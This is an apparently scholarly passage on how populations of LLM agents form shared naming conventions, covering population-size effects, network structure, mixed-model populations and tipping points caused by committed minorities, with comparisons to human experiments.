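The choice rules extracted from Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 make much larger sweeps practical. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* simulates populations of two to more than 10,000 agents playing for points with eleven pairs of words. It calls the word that a population settles on more often the strong word, and the other the weak word.

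For every model and pair, the strong word won a larger share of runs as the population grew, and above some threshold it won every run that reached agreement. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", for example, "African" won 63%, 72%, 98% and then 100% of runs at four increasing population sizes. The threshold varied widely. The outcome was already completely predictable with two Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall", but it still depended partly on chance in populations of up to about 10,000 QwQ agents choosing between "Black" and "White".

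The time to agreement also changes with population size. Small populations agree on one word or the other within a few rounds, because a couple of chance matches early on fill most agents' memories. In medium-sized populations, some runs end quickly, while in others both words stay in use for a long time. In larger populations, runs that end on the weak word take longer on average than runs that end on the strong word, and above some size the weak word never wins.

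Later simulations with the same choice rules offer a rough check on Tanaka's formula. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, well-mixed populations using GPT-4o's rule settled on "she" over "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with 5,000 or more. A 95% share means odds of 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.9. The formula makes the logarithm of the odds proportional to population size, so with 5,000 agents it should be about 15, and "he" should win less than one run in a million. The simulations are consistent with this prediction, but they would also fit many other formulas.

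If the proportionality held down to 24 agents, "she" would win only about 52% of runs at that size, and a researcher would need about 8,000 runs to tell this from chance.

### Basins of attraction

The researchers explain the predictable outcomes by working out what an infinitely large population would do. Luck averages out completely in such a population, so its future follows from its present state. Physicists call this a mean-field theory. The equation is

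dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

Here x_k is the fraction of agents whose memory is in state k, one of the 1,365 possible histories. P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents that leave state k because they have played again, and the double sum counts those that enter it.

The choice rule gives every P_k(i, j). For example, a Llama 3.1 agent that remembers one interaction, in which it played Q and its partner played M, picks M with probability 0.951. An agent with an empty memory picks M with probability 0.508. If the two meet, both play M with probability 0.951 × 0.508 ≈ 0.48, in which case the first agent's memory becomes "Q–M, then M–M".

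The population can settle when every agent's memory is full of the same word. A calculation of what happens after a tiny disturbance shows whether this agreement would last. In Llama populations that all use "White", a few agents with "African" in their memories begin a takeover, and their number grows by about 54% in the time it takes each agent to play once on average. In populations that all use "African", a disturbance shrinks by about 36% over the same time. Agreement on "White" is therefore unstable, and a large population will not stay there.

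With GPT-4o and Phi-4, however, agreement on either word is stable for all eleven pairs. Large populations settle on the strong word because every run starts with empty memories, and this starting point is in the strong word's basin of attraction. A word's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the population ends up agreeing on that word.

As a simplified example, suppose each agent's first choice between M and Q is a fair coin toss, and the population settles on M if at least 45% of first choices are M and on Q otherwise. With 24 agents, the population settles on Q in about 27% of runs. With 1,000 agents, it does so in fewer than one run in a thousand. The agents choose the same way in both cases, but in a large population the share choosing M is almost never far enough from 50% to cross the 45% boundary. The closer the boundary is to 50%, the larger the population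 has to be before the outcome becomes predictable.

Anagnou and Salge point out that the losing word can also be a stable equilibrium, even though large populations never reach it from the usual start. In that case, if everyone already used the losing word, they would have good reason to keep using it. This makes the winning word arbitrary in roughly Lewis's sense, but not by O'Connor's measure.

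### Populations that stop agreeing

Small Llama populations can agree on one word from the pair "old" and "young", or from the pair "less" and "more", but large ones often fail to. The mean-field theory explains this failure for "less" and "more". Agreement on either word is unstable, so when nearly all agents use one, the other spreads again. Small populations can still reach full agreement through a chance run of choices, but this becomes less likely as the number of agents grows.

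A fixed time limit can also make a slow system look as though it has failed, as Wu and Xiao (2026) warn in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*. The risk grows with population size because consensus by drift takes more rounds in larger populations. For the two Llama pairs, stopping too early is an unlikely explanation. The first simulations stopped after 1,000 population rounds, but the later study of networks allowed 100,000, and well-mixed populations still did not agree.

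ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes limits on group size that De Marzo and colleagues found in a different game. Agreement broke down above about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B and about 80 with GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement in a group of 1,000, the largest tested. These limits do not apply directly to naming games, because agents in that game could see the state of the whole population, while naming-game agents know only about their own recent interactions.

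### Planning a size sweep

At a single population size, a preference and a lottery can look the same. If two labels each win half the runs with eight agents, luck may be hiding a preference. If one label wins every run with 800 agents, the agents may have only a tiny preference. A statement from City St George's, the London university where Baronchelli works, gives the advice as "you have to sweep the range". The patterns are easier to interpret:

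| As the population grows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Each of two labels keeps winning about half the runs | A lottery, or a preference too small to matter at these sizes |
| One label wins more and more of the runs | A weak preference that acts throughout the game |
| One label wins almost every run, even with two agents | A strong preference, which may or may not show in an agent with no history |
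| The favoured label changes | A preference that depends on what agents remember |
| Fewer runs reach agreement | A stable mixture of labels, or runs that are too short |

A sweep over population sizes can also save money. With 24 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, M won 65% of runs, and confirming a preference of that size would take about 110 runs. If Tanaka's formula applies, the same preference would make M win about 93% of runs with 100 agents, and a dozen runs would almost certainly reveal it. Each 100-agent run needs about four times as many model calls per population round, but the dozen together would still need less than half as many calls as the 110 smaller runs. If M still won about half the runs with 100 or 200 agents, the original 65% was probably luck.

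The prompt has to stay the same at every population size. In a game about donations, Wu and Xiao told agents the population size and how many others had reported a partner for keeping a donation. When the prompt gave only the number of reports, they detected no effect of the stated size. When it also gave the percentage, the stated size did affect the agents' choices. Ashery and colleagues' prompt never mentions a population, so their agents cannot respond to its size. If a designer added "you are one of 500 players", the prompt would change along with the population size.

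Finally, researchers should count the labels that populations agree on, not just the labels that are most popular at the end. If 10,000 agents ignored one another and each picked M with probability 50.8%, M would come out ahead in about 95% of runs, because a sample that large usually reflects even a small bias. But no population would have formed a convention.

### Whether the two accounts agree

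Both accounts predict that a weak preference becomes decisive in large populations, but they differ on whether that preference depends on an agent's history. In Tanaka's model it is a fixed bias in every message, so testing a lone agent with no history often enough would reveal which label will win. With the extracted choice rules, the preference can depend on what an agent remembers, so the same test may miss it or point to the wrong label.

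The results for Llama 3.1 with Q and M fit either account. A fixed tilt of 50.8%, with α at 0.2, gives M a 98% chance in each run, so M would win all 40 runs about 43% of the time. The results for the earlier Llama 3 model are much harder to explain with a fixed tilt. Its lone agents picked M 48.7% of the time, so the formula predicts that Q wins nearly every run, yet M won all 40. Even allowing for sampling error, the highest tilt towards M consistent with the lone agents' choices is 50.1%. That would give M only about a 62% chance per run, and the probability of 40 wins in a row would be about one in 200 million. A much smaller α would raise M's chance, but it would also mean that agents barely respond to each new interaction, whereas these agents nearly always switch after a failure.

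The extracted rules give an even clearer case, in which Llama reverses from "straight" to "gay" only in populations of six or more agents. A fixed preference would favour the same word at every size.

The accounts fit together better if h is the average preference of agents during play rather than the preference of an agent with no history. After two interactions, Llama 3.1 agents picked M about 56.3% of the time, which gives an h of 0.25, eight times the earlier value. With 24 agents and α = 0.2, the formula then predicts that M wins almost every run. But after one interaction the same agents leaned towards Q, so a researcher needs the whole choice rule to work out the right average, and with that rule can simulate the population directly.

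A more direct test would repeat the runs across population sizes with the neutral version of the choice rule, but restore the preference after only one kind of history, such as two failures in a row. This would show how large a population has to be before that preference alone determines which label wins.

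## Changing who meets whom and which models take part

Researchers can also change only who meets whom, keeping the choice rule and the population size fixed. If agents ignored their partners and just expressed a preference from training, the pairing would make no difference. So if a different pairing changes which label wins, or whether the agents agree at all, they must have influenced one another. An unchanged result doesn't rule out influence, because agents can influence one another strongly and still settle on the same label under every pairing.

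In some networks a few agents play far more often than the rest, and an agent with a longer history may choose differently even if it never reacts to its partners' labels. Comparisons between networks are therefore cleanest when every agent has the same number of interactions.

Mixing different models tests for a shared prior more directly. Suppose half the agents pick F 90% of the time and the other half pick Q 90% of the time. As with private names, a large population of such agents matches only about half the time if the agents don't influence each other. The test works only if the models differ. Models trained on similar text may share a favourite letter, and they often share habits too. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 histories from their Gemini 2.0 Flash runs to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini, from ten options, in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did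 so in 94.2%.

### The same choice rules on different networks

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (October 2026) applies the first test to the choice rules extracted from Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. The researchers simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents, either well mixed or on one of three sparser networks:

- In the regular network, each agent has four partners, assigned at random and kept for the whole run.
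- In the nearly even network, each agent has at least four partners and the average is just under five.
- In the hub network, about half the agents have four or five partners, while a few hubs have dozens.

Each combination of model, word pair, network and population size had 1,000 runs, or 300 with 100,000 agents. Every run reached agreement except in the two Llama pairs that often fail to agree, and the network changed which word usually won in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair. Anagnou and Salge argue that if repeated runs under the same conditions can no longer produce different conventions, the regularity is "social scaffolding" and not a norm. On that view, many of these large populations have no norm, even though their agents respond to one another.

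Both exceptions are GPT-4o pairs. With "she" and "he", the winner depends on the network. The table shows the share of runs that "he" won.

| Agents | Well mixed | Four fixed partners each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 100% |

The reversal becomes more reliable as the population grows, so luck can't explain it. When the words were "tall" and "short", "tall" won at least 99.5% of well-mixed runs, while "short" won at least 94.5% of runs on the regular network. The model, the words and the choice rule were the same throughout, so both reversals are interaction effects.

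### What repeated partners change

To find out why networks matter, the researchers used a control they call an annealed network. Each agent keeps the same number of partners, but the script reshuffles all the connections before every interaction. Agents with many partners still play more often than others, but no agent can build up a shared history with particular neighbours.

On the regular network, this control is equivalent to a well-mixed population, because constant reshuffling makes every pair of agents equally likely to meet. Any difference between the fixed regular network and the well-mixed population, including the switch from "she" to "he", must therefore come from agents meeting the same partners repeatedly.

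Repeated meetings change what agents remember. An agent with four partners and a window of five interactions always has at least one partner in its memory twice, and that partner's second choice may have been a reaction to the agent's own first choice. In a well-mixed population of 10,000, an agent almost never has the same partner in its memory twice. Agents on the sparse network therefore encounter different histories from agents in the well-mixed population, and a choice rule whose preferred word depends on the history can end up favouring a different word.

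The control's result is clearest for "young" and "old", one of the two pairs on which large well-mixed Llama populations never agree. With four fixed partners each, the agents agreed in every run at every size, usually within 80 population rounds. When the script kept reshuffling the partners, no run ended in agreement. A shared prior cannot explain these differences, since the agents had the same preferences in all three cases.

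Fixed partners helped much less with the labels "more" and "less". Only 10% of runs with 1,000 agents reached agreement on the regular network, and none did in larger populations. Fixed partners still sped up agreement in small populations. With 200 agents, agreement took 87 population rounds on average with four fixed partners and about 189,000 in a well-mixed population.

These cases are unusual because sparse networks normally slow agreement. GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4 populations generally agreed fastest when well mixed and slowest on the regular network. QwQ populations took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long on the regular network as when well mixed, depending on the word pair. When each agent had 16 partners instead of four, they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 partners the slowdown nearly vanished. Llama did not follow this pattern, and for three of its word pairs the order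 of the networks was completely reversed.

Meeting the same partners repeatedly causes part of the delay. On the hub network, constant reshuffling shortened the time to agreement by 14% in the median case and by 45% for the ten slowest combinations. Neighbours who have agreed on a word keep confirming it for one another even if the rest of the population uses the other word. This also hindered agreement among the people who played on ring networks in Centola and Baronchelli's experiment.

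The hub network also shows that an agent's success depends mainly on how close the whole population is to agreeing on a label, and little on how much the agent itself has played. Hubs play about 12.6 times as often as agents with four or five partners. If success depended only on an agent's own play, hubs would reach a given match rate 12.6 times sooner, but in the median case they reached it only about 1.5 times sooner.

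These experiments used the socially loaded word pairs from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, not arbitrary labels. This doesn't weaken the comparison between networks, since the words stay the same. But two in 42 isn't a sound estimate of how often changing the network would change which of two meaningless strings wins.

### Memory and local agreement

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (June 2026) varied the network as well as the memory window, using eight networks in which each of the 16 agents had three fixed partners. Four, which they call decentralized, have short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four, which they call centralized, have longer paths or tight clusters. They ran each combination of network and window 18 times.

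They measured how long each run took to settle, meaning that the number of letters in use stayed close to its final level. Longer memory had opposite effects on the two kinds of network:

| Network | Window of 2 | Window of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 419 interactions | 615 interactions |
| Centralized | 926 interactions | 190 interactions |

The centralized networks with long memories settled fastest because each cluster quickly fixed on its own letter, without the whole network agreeing on one. On both kinds of network, longer memory left more letters in use at the end.

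A population can have a high match rate while still using two conventions. Sixteen agents with three partners each have 24 connections. If each half of the population uses a different letter and only two connections join the halves, the other 22 always produce a match, so the match rate is 92%. On the centralized networks, the actual rates in the last 50 interactions were between 89% and 94%. Researchers therefore need to count the labels still in use as well as the matches.

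In all eight networks, the agents that link different parts of the network matched less often than the others. They received conflicting evidence from their neighbours, and a longer memory kept more of it in the prompt. All agents ran on the same model, so position alone made some of them less successful.

### Pairing agents that already agree

A script can also choose partners during the game. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026), ten agents chose among ten artificial labels for 200 rounds, each meeting at most one partner per round. The researchers picked labels that were a single token for every participating model, shuffled their order in every prompt, and read each agent's probabilities for all ten labels.

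Saab and Abdallah first measured how much agreement a shared prior could produce without any history. They ran 45 single-model populations with random pairing and left past interactions out of the prompts. None of these runs ended in agreement. Between 21% and 26% of pairs matched in the last round, compared with the 10% expected from random choices, so the models shared some preferences, but not nearly enough to produce a convention. When the prompts included the last three or ten interactions, all five models reached full agreement at some point in every run. In a separate control, they kept a history in the prompt but removed the partners' labels, and agreement disappeared completely.

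The researchers then paired agents only if their label probabilities in the previous round had been similar. When all ten agents ran on Qwen2.5-32B and had a partner in every round, the population never agreed in 126 runs with memory. It reached lasting agreement in every comparable run with the other pairing methods they tried, including random pairing. The agents had the same prior in both cases, so the prior was not enough to bring them to agreement when the pairing rule kept the emerging groups apart.

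In a population of four different models, similarity pairing also left some agents without partners for long periods. Saab and Abdallah used several controls to separate the effect of these gaps from the effect of partner choice. The table shows how many runs with memory ended in agreement.

| How the script formed pairs | Ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Similar agents only | 21 of 126 |
| The same participants, paired at random | 31 of 126 |
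| The same number of pairs, with random participants | 78 of 126 |
| Everyone paired, with the most similar partners available | 0 of 18 |
| Mainly agents whose last labels differed | 14 of 18 |

Changing only the partners helped the models reach agreement a little, and spreading the interactions more evenly helped much more. But even with equal participation, the models did not reach agreement in any run where the script paired everyone with similar partners.

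Similarity pairing might have sorted agents by model, since each model has its own default preferences. Saab and Abdallah therefore subtracted those defaults before measuring similarity, and still none of 189 runs ended in agreement. The control is imperfect because it also reduced the number of pairs that qualified to meet, from about 2.8 to 1.7 per round with memory.

### Populations of different models

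Saab and Abdallah also changed which models took part. The results below are for random pairing with a window of three interactions, and each row covers only three runs.

| The ten agents | Agreed at some point | Agreed throughout the last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 in three sizes (32B, 14B, 7B) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The same, with TinyLlama replacing two 7B agents | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The same, with Yi-1.5-6B replacing two 7B agents | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
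| Qwen2.5 (32B, 7B), Yi and TinyLlama | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Populations of only Yi agents reached agreement in 17 of 18 runs with memory. The population in the last row, however, repeatedly split by model family, with eight agents on "sol" and two on "vel". Yi agents had about a thousand chances to adopt a different label they had just seen from another model, but did so only 1.5% to 3% of the time.

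Yi had no strong preference for "vel" when it had no history, so a shared prior among copies probably doesn't explain this result, even though it resembles what such a prior would produce. The models differed in how they reacted to evidence. Saab and Abdallah gave each model three past interactions that all showed the same label. The Qwen models followed it in all 30 tests with each label. Yi followed "sol" in 15 tests and "vel" in 22, while TinyLlama followed "sol" in all 30 and "vel" in none.

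Mixing models can also make agreement more stable. Populations of only Qwen2.5-14B agents reached agreement in all 72 comparable runs with memory, but they lost it every time, and none held it throughout the last 20 rounds. The mixed Qwen population, which included 14B agents, held its agreement in all three runs. The 14B model's choices depend heavily on the latest interaction, so a single mismatch can easily change its choice. Partners running on steadier models may have produced fewer mismatches.

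For each of seven model families, Minegishi and colleagues (October 2026) built a population of eight agents running on a large model, eight on a medium one and eight on a small one. They filled all 20 memory slots of every agent with a meaningless five-letter string, using a different string for each model. The prompt offered no reward for matching. When such a population agrees on one string, at least two thirds of its agents have given up the only label they remembered at the start, so the initial preferences alone could not have produced the agreement.

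In all seven families, the strongest model's string won most often over 108 runs, followed by the medium model's and then the small one's. When 12 agents of a larger model met 12 of a smaller one, the larger model's string won 67% of runs for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude 5 and 83% for Qwen 3.5. When three models of similar size from different families met, their strings won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, much closer to an even split.

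Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to how strongly each model exaggerates the majority in its memory, which they call assertion strength. With two labels, their equation for the share x of the first label becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[w₁x − w₂(1 − x)],

where w₁ and w₂ are the assertion strengths of the models that started with each label. The first label gains ground when w₁x is greater than w₂(1 − x), that is, when

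x > w₂ / (w₁ + w₂).

For the largest and smallest Gemma 4 models, the fitted strengths are 3.44 and 2.52, which puts the boundary at about 42%. A population that starts at 50% is therefore on the larger model's side, though chance can still carry a small population across the boundary. The fitted strengths describe the runs well, but Minegishi and colleagues estimated them from those same runs. Whether testing each model alone can predict the winner is still an open question.

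Results from a different task give reason to doubt that larger models are generally more influential. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, had models classify short texts, for example as sarcastic or literal, and then reconsider after seeing another model's answer and explanation. Unlike in a naming game, the texts had human-assigned labels and each pair exchanged views only once. How much the answers changed depended more on the model receiving the other's answer than on the one giving it. When the two models in a pair were different, larger models were no more persuasive than smaller ones.

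The two results are compatible if larger models win naming games by holding on to their labels. An agent that keeps its label also keeps repeating it, which can influence other agents over many interactions. In Minegishi and colleagues' two-label runs, the larger models' agents abandoned their original label much less than the smaller models' agents did. Laustsen and colleagues also found that a firm opinion doesn't guarantee resistance. Gemma 27B gave the same answer in all ten repetitions for 99.95% of the sarcasm texts, yet it was the model most easily swayed by others.

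Researchers could use the extracted choice rules to test mixed populations more precisely, by simulating QwQ agents, whose populations favour "her" over "his", alongside Llama agents, whose populations favour "his" over "her". Varying the proportions would show whether the opposite collective biases cancel out, split the population or lead it to adopt the preference of the more strongly biased model.

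### When each model has its own "natural" choice

A model may make an arbitrary choice as if it were obvious to its partner too. Hayler and colleagues (November 2026) studied this in their cat-and-dog game, which is a one-off signalling game rather than a naming game. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog and can turn on a light. The other player, Bob, sees only the light and guesses the animal. Both gain 10 points if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can also give up 5 points to show Bob the animal, which leaves them with 5 points overall if Bob then guesses correctly.

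The rules don't specify whether the light means cat or dog. If p is the probability that Bob reads the signal correctly, signalling earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average. This is more than the 5 earned by showing the animal only if p is above 75%. With an unknown partner who is equally likely to use either code, p is 50%, so Alice should show the animal.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", so two copies of it could coordinate and appear to have a convention without any shared history. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", but then called its own choice the usual one. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that the natural convention was for the light to mean "dog", and the pair lost points.

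Most models did not have a consistent "natural" choice to share. Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical copy, which should have helped any model with a stable preference, but the models did worse. GPT-5.2 had been using the light to show which animal it saw in about 75% of cases, but now did so in only about 5%. It turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing about the animal. Being copies of one model therefore doesn't guarantee a shared preference, and a model's confidence that one choice is natural is poor evidence that its partner will agree.

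Players in a naming game can correct such mistakes because they learn from earlier rounds. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a shared history is enough when one partner is a person and the other is GPT-5. In its reference game, one player described an abstract figure in words, the other tried to pick it out of a grid of ten, and both then saw the result. The players swapped roles over 50 rounds, and each figure came up five times. Some descriptions fit a figure better than others, whereas the labels in a naming game are arbitrary.

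| Pair | Correct at first | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% |

The copies of GPT-5 were wrong almost half the time at first, so they did not start with a shared solution. They needed the feedback, and with it they overtook the people. The mixed pairs received the same feedback but improved much less.

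Part of the difference was style. People usually compared a figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 wrote long geometric descriptions. When its partner was a person, GPT-5 also reused its successful descriptions no more often than its unsuccessful ones. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed it to use short comparisons. Its messages became as short as people's, and it reused successful descriptions more often than unsuccessful ones. Accuracy improved slightly, but the mixed pairs still did clearly worse than pairs of people.

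Jones and colleagues suggest that partners must interpret the figures in compatible ways before they can build on each other's descriptions, and that copies of a model do so because they share an architecture, training data and prompt. If so, a shared prior can help agents form a convention through interaction even when it does not supply the convention. Arbitrary labels leave much less room for this, because agents can interpret only their record of who chose what.

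## Testing an established convention with a committed minority

Once a population agrees on a label, researchers can test the convention by making some agents, called a committed minority, always use the other label. The remaining agents should switch to that label if they respond to their partners and the minority is large enough, but they should keep their own if they are only expressing a preference from training. The smallest minority that makes them switch is called the critical mass.

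Ashery and colleagues ran this test with the labels Q and M:

1. They filled every agent's memory with matches on one label, as if the population had agreed long ago.
2. They made some of the agents play the other label in every interaction, regardless of memory.
3. They let the game run and looked for a flip, which they defined as matches in at least 95% of the last 3N interactions.
4. They looked for the smallest minority that produced a flip, and repeated the test with the two labels exchanged.

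Researchers can fill the agents' memories by script to test agreement on a label that a population would never choose by itself. With a very small minority, though, the 95% rule can be met even if the minority has persuaded nobody. One committed agent among 48 takes part in only one interaction in 24, so about 96% of interactions match even if no other agent switches. Researchers therefore also have to check which label the other agents use, as Ashery and colleagues did.

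### Where a threshold comes from

In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) worked out the theory for the minimal naming game with two labels, A and B. A share p of the population always says A, and everyone else starts with only B. While most agents use B, an agent that learns A will probably soon drop it. Until then, it says A half the time it speaks, and so passes A on to other agents.

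In a very large population, the shares of uncommitted agents with only A, only B or both change as follows:

dn_A/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_AB n_A + (3/2) p n_AB

dn_B/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_AB n_B − p n_B

In the second equation, the first and last terms count B-only agents that hear A from A-only and committed agents. The middle terms count agents with both labels that settle on B, minus the B-only agents that learn A from agents with both labels.

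With 5% of the population committed to A, the equations settle with about 89% still having only B, 5.5% having both labels, and fewer than 1% converted to A. This steady state exists only while the committed fraction, p, is below about 9.8%. The share with only B is still 65% just below that value but falls to zero just above it, where everyone ends up with A.

A finite population always adopts the committed minority's label eventually, because no agent is committed to the established one. Xie and colleagues found that the time this takes grows exponentially with population size when the minority's share of the population is below the threshold, but only logarithmically when it is above. In a population of 24, the two cases are much harder to tell apart, and the measured threshold depends on how long the researcher waits.

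The 10% figure is specific to these rules. According to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), it falls to about 7% if only the hearer updates its inventory after a success. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives a range of 10% to 40% for populations whose members differ in how committed they are. A threshold also appears under other rules. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim found one after adding two adjustable parameters in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game* (2014).

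### The experiment with people

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. As in the earlier human experiment, randomly paired players typed a name for a face. Players earned $0.10 for a match and lost $0.10 for a mismatch. Once no more than two players in a group deviated from a common name, the confederates all began entering another one, such as "Mary", and kept doing so until the end. The experimenters chose names that had often become conventions in previous studies, so that the new name would be a reasonable alternative. Participants couldn't tell confederates from other players.

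The ten groups formed five pairs. In each pair, the committed minority made up less than 25% of one group and at least 25% of the other. All five smaller minorities failed, and on average only 6% of the ordinary players in those groups were using the new name at the end. All five larger minorities succeeded, and between 72% and 100% of the ordinary players in their groups adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair, the successful minority had only one more member than the one that failed.

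Centola and colleagues had predicted a threshold near 25% from a simple model, described in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). In the model, each agent says the name it has heard most often in its last M interactions as hearer. With M at 12, this rule correctly predicted about 80% of what players typed, and simulations put the threshold at 24.2%.

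A short calculation shows why a committed minority of 25% can overturn the convention when one of 20% cannot. With 20% committed, an ordinary agent hears the new name in 20% of its interactions on average. By chance, about 1.2% of ordinary agents will have heard it more often than the old one (counting ties as half). These agents start saying the new name, which raises its share to 20.9%, and slightly more agents then switch. The increases shrink quickly, and the share stops at about 21%. With 25% committed, the share keeps rising until the new name has a majority.

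The same calculation gives a threshold of about 11% for a memory of three interactions and 17% for a memory of five. Centola and colleagues found that the threshold rises to 40% with a memory of 100 in simulations. They stress that 25% is not a universal value.

Simulations also show that if a match on the new name is worth twice as much to agents as a match on the old one, a committed minority of less than 10% is enough to overturn the convention. The threshold therefore depends on what agents prefer as well as how much they remember. A researcher who measures the threshold for switching from one name to the other, but not back, can't separate the two effects.

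### Critical mass in language models

Ashery and colleagues measured both directions. M is the strong label, which populations usually settle on, and Q the weak one.

| Model | Agents | Memory window | Runs | Committed agents needed to displace M | Needed to displace Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 3 | 3 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 5 | 10 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 10 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
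| Llama 2 | 24 | 5 | 10 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Excluding the zero, the critical mass ranged from 2% to 67%, so the largest committed group needed was a majority. In three of the four models, the critical mass was higher when the established convention was the strong label. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no difference, which is consistent with its weak collective bias, but with 24 agents the test can't detect a gap much smaller than four percentage points.

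The figures for different models are not strictly comparable. Llama 3 had twice as many agents, a shorter memory and only three runs. Ashery and colleagues also set its time limit differently, giving both of its labels the same amount of time, while the other models had 30 population rounds to flip. The shorter memory alone could have a large effect, since agents that followed the majority in their memory would have a threshold of 11% with Llama 3's window and 17% with the others'. Llama 3 may therefore look easier to tip than it would with five interactions in memory. Comparing the two labels within a model is safer, because each model played under the same conditions in both directions.

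Llama 2's thresholds are high in both directions, so a preference for M can't fully explain them. Even when ten of the 24 agents were committed to playing M, its populations did not reliably abandon Q in the time allowed. Llama 2 agents seem to respond weakly to their partners whatever the label. The model's difficulty with counting labels may also have slowed their response to the change.

Bin Tareaf tested SILICA's smaller models with minorities of 10% to 40% in populations of 24. The estimate for each model is the smallest tested share that overturned the convention in at least half the runs.

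| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Flipped at 20% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| Flipped at 30% | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B |
| Flipped at 40% | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3 mini |
| Never flipped | Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B |
| No convention to overturn | Qwen1.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Not tested | R1-Distill |

None of the seven estimates falls within the human range of 21% to 25%, but this is weak evidence of a difference, because in a population of 24 that range spans only five to six agents. The estimates are also multiples of ten percentage points. If Bin Tareaf tested no share between 20% and 30% for a given model, a result of 30% could mean a true threshold of 23%. The spread of the estimates is better evidence that the models differ from people and from one another, since five of the seven needed at least 30% and two other models kept the established name even against a 40% minority. Bin Tareaf gives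 one threshold per model, so these results can't show how much of the resistance comes from a preference for the established name.

### A convention that collapses without a challenge

The zero for Llama 3.1 means its populations gave up Q without any committed agents. Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with matches on Q and added none, and the population switched to M immediately. A population started on M stayed there apart from minor fluctuations. Populations of the other three models kept whichever label they started with.

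The probabilities Ashery and colleagues published for shorter histories suggest how this happens. After two matches on Q, a Llama 3.1 agent still plays M 1.1% of the time. In a population of 24, where agents make 48 choices per population round, that would produce a stray M about every two rounds. The partner, having succeeded with Q before, has now failed against M. Agents whose history contains only those two interactions play M next 93.6% of the time, so one stray M can quickly lead a second agent to play M. In the opposite direction, strays are about ten times rarer, and an agent that has just failed with M switches to Q 84.1% of the time. The probabilities may be somewhat different for agents with full memories, but a similar imbalance would be enough for Q to collapse.

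The choice rules extracted from Llama 3.1 produce the same behavior with other labels. In 15 of the conditions tested in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, populations of 10,000 agents that started in full agreement on "her" or "short" abandoned the word without any committed agents.

These cases raise doubt about whether M is a convention for Llama 3.1, since a convention needs a workable alternative. Q would have earned the same points, but the agents don't keep using it even when everyone else does.

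### How mismatches convert an agent

An agent has a window of five interactions, all of them matches on Q. Its next five partners play M, Q, M, M and M. The table shows how the agent responds under two simple rules. Under the first, it copies its last partner's choice. Under the second, it plays whatever most of its last five partners played.

| Partner plays | Agent copying its last partner | Agent following the majority | M's among the last five partners |
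|---|---|---|---|
| M | Q, mismatch | Q, mismatch | 1 |
| Q | M, mismatch | Q, match | 1 |
| M | Q, mismatch | Q, mismatch | 2 |
| M | M, match | Q, mismatch | 3 |
| M | M, match | M, match | 4 |

Both agents end up playing M, and by then their old matches on Q have dropped out of the window. The first agent switched after one mismatch, switched back after another, and settled on M after meeting two M's in a row. The second switched only after three mismatches. Bin Tareaf describes a similar process in one SILICA run, where six committed agents out of 24 converted the other 18 within 162 interactions. By that point, an ordinary agent would have met a committed one three or four times on average.

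With two labels, copying the last partner is the same as repeating a label after a success and switching after a failure. Llama 3.1 agents almost always do this after their first interaction. If they always did, there would be no critical mass. When two ordinary agents mismatch, they exchange labels, so the number using M stays the same. When an ordinary agent playing Q meets a committed one, the ordinary agent switches to M while the committed agent keeps it, so the number using M rises by one. A single committed agent among 24 would then convert about 93% of the others in 30 population rounds, and the rest later.

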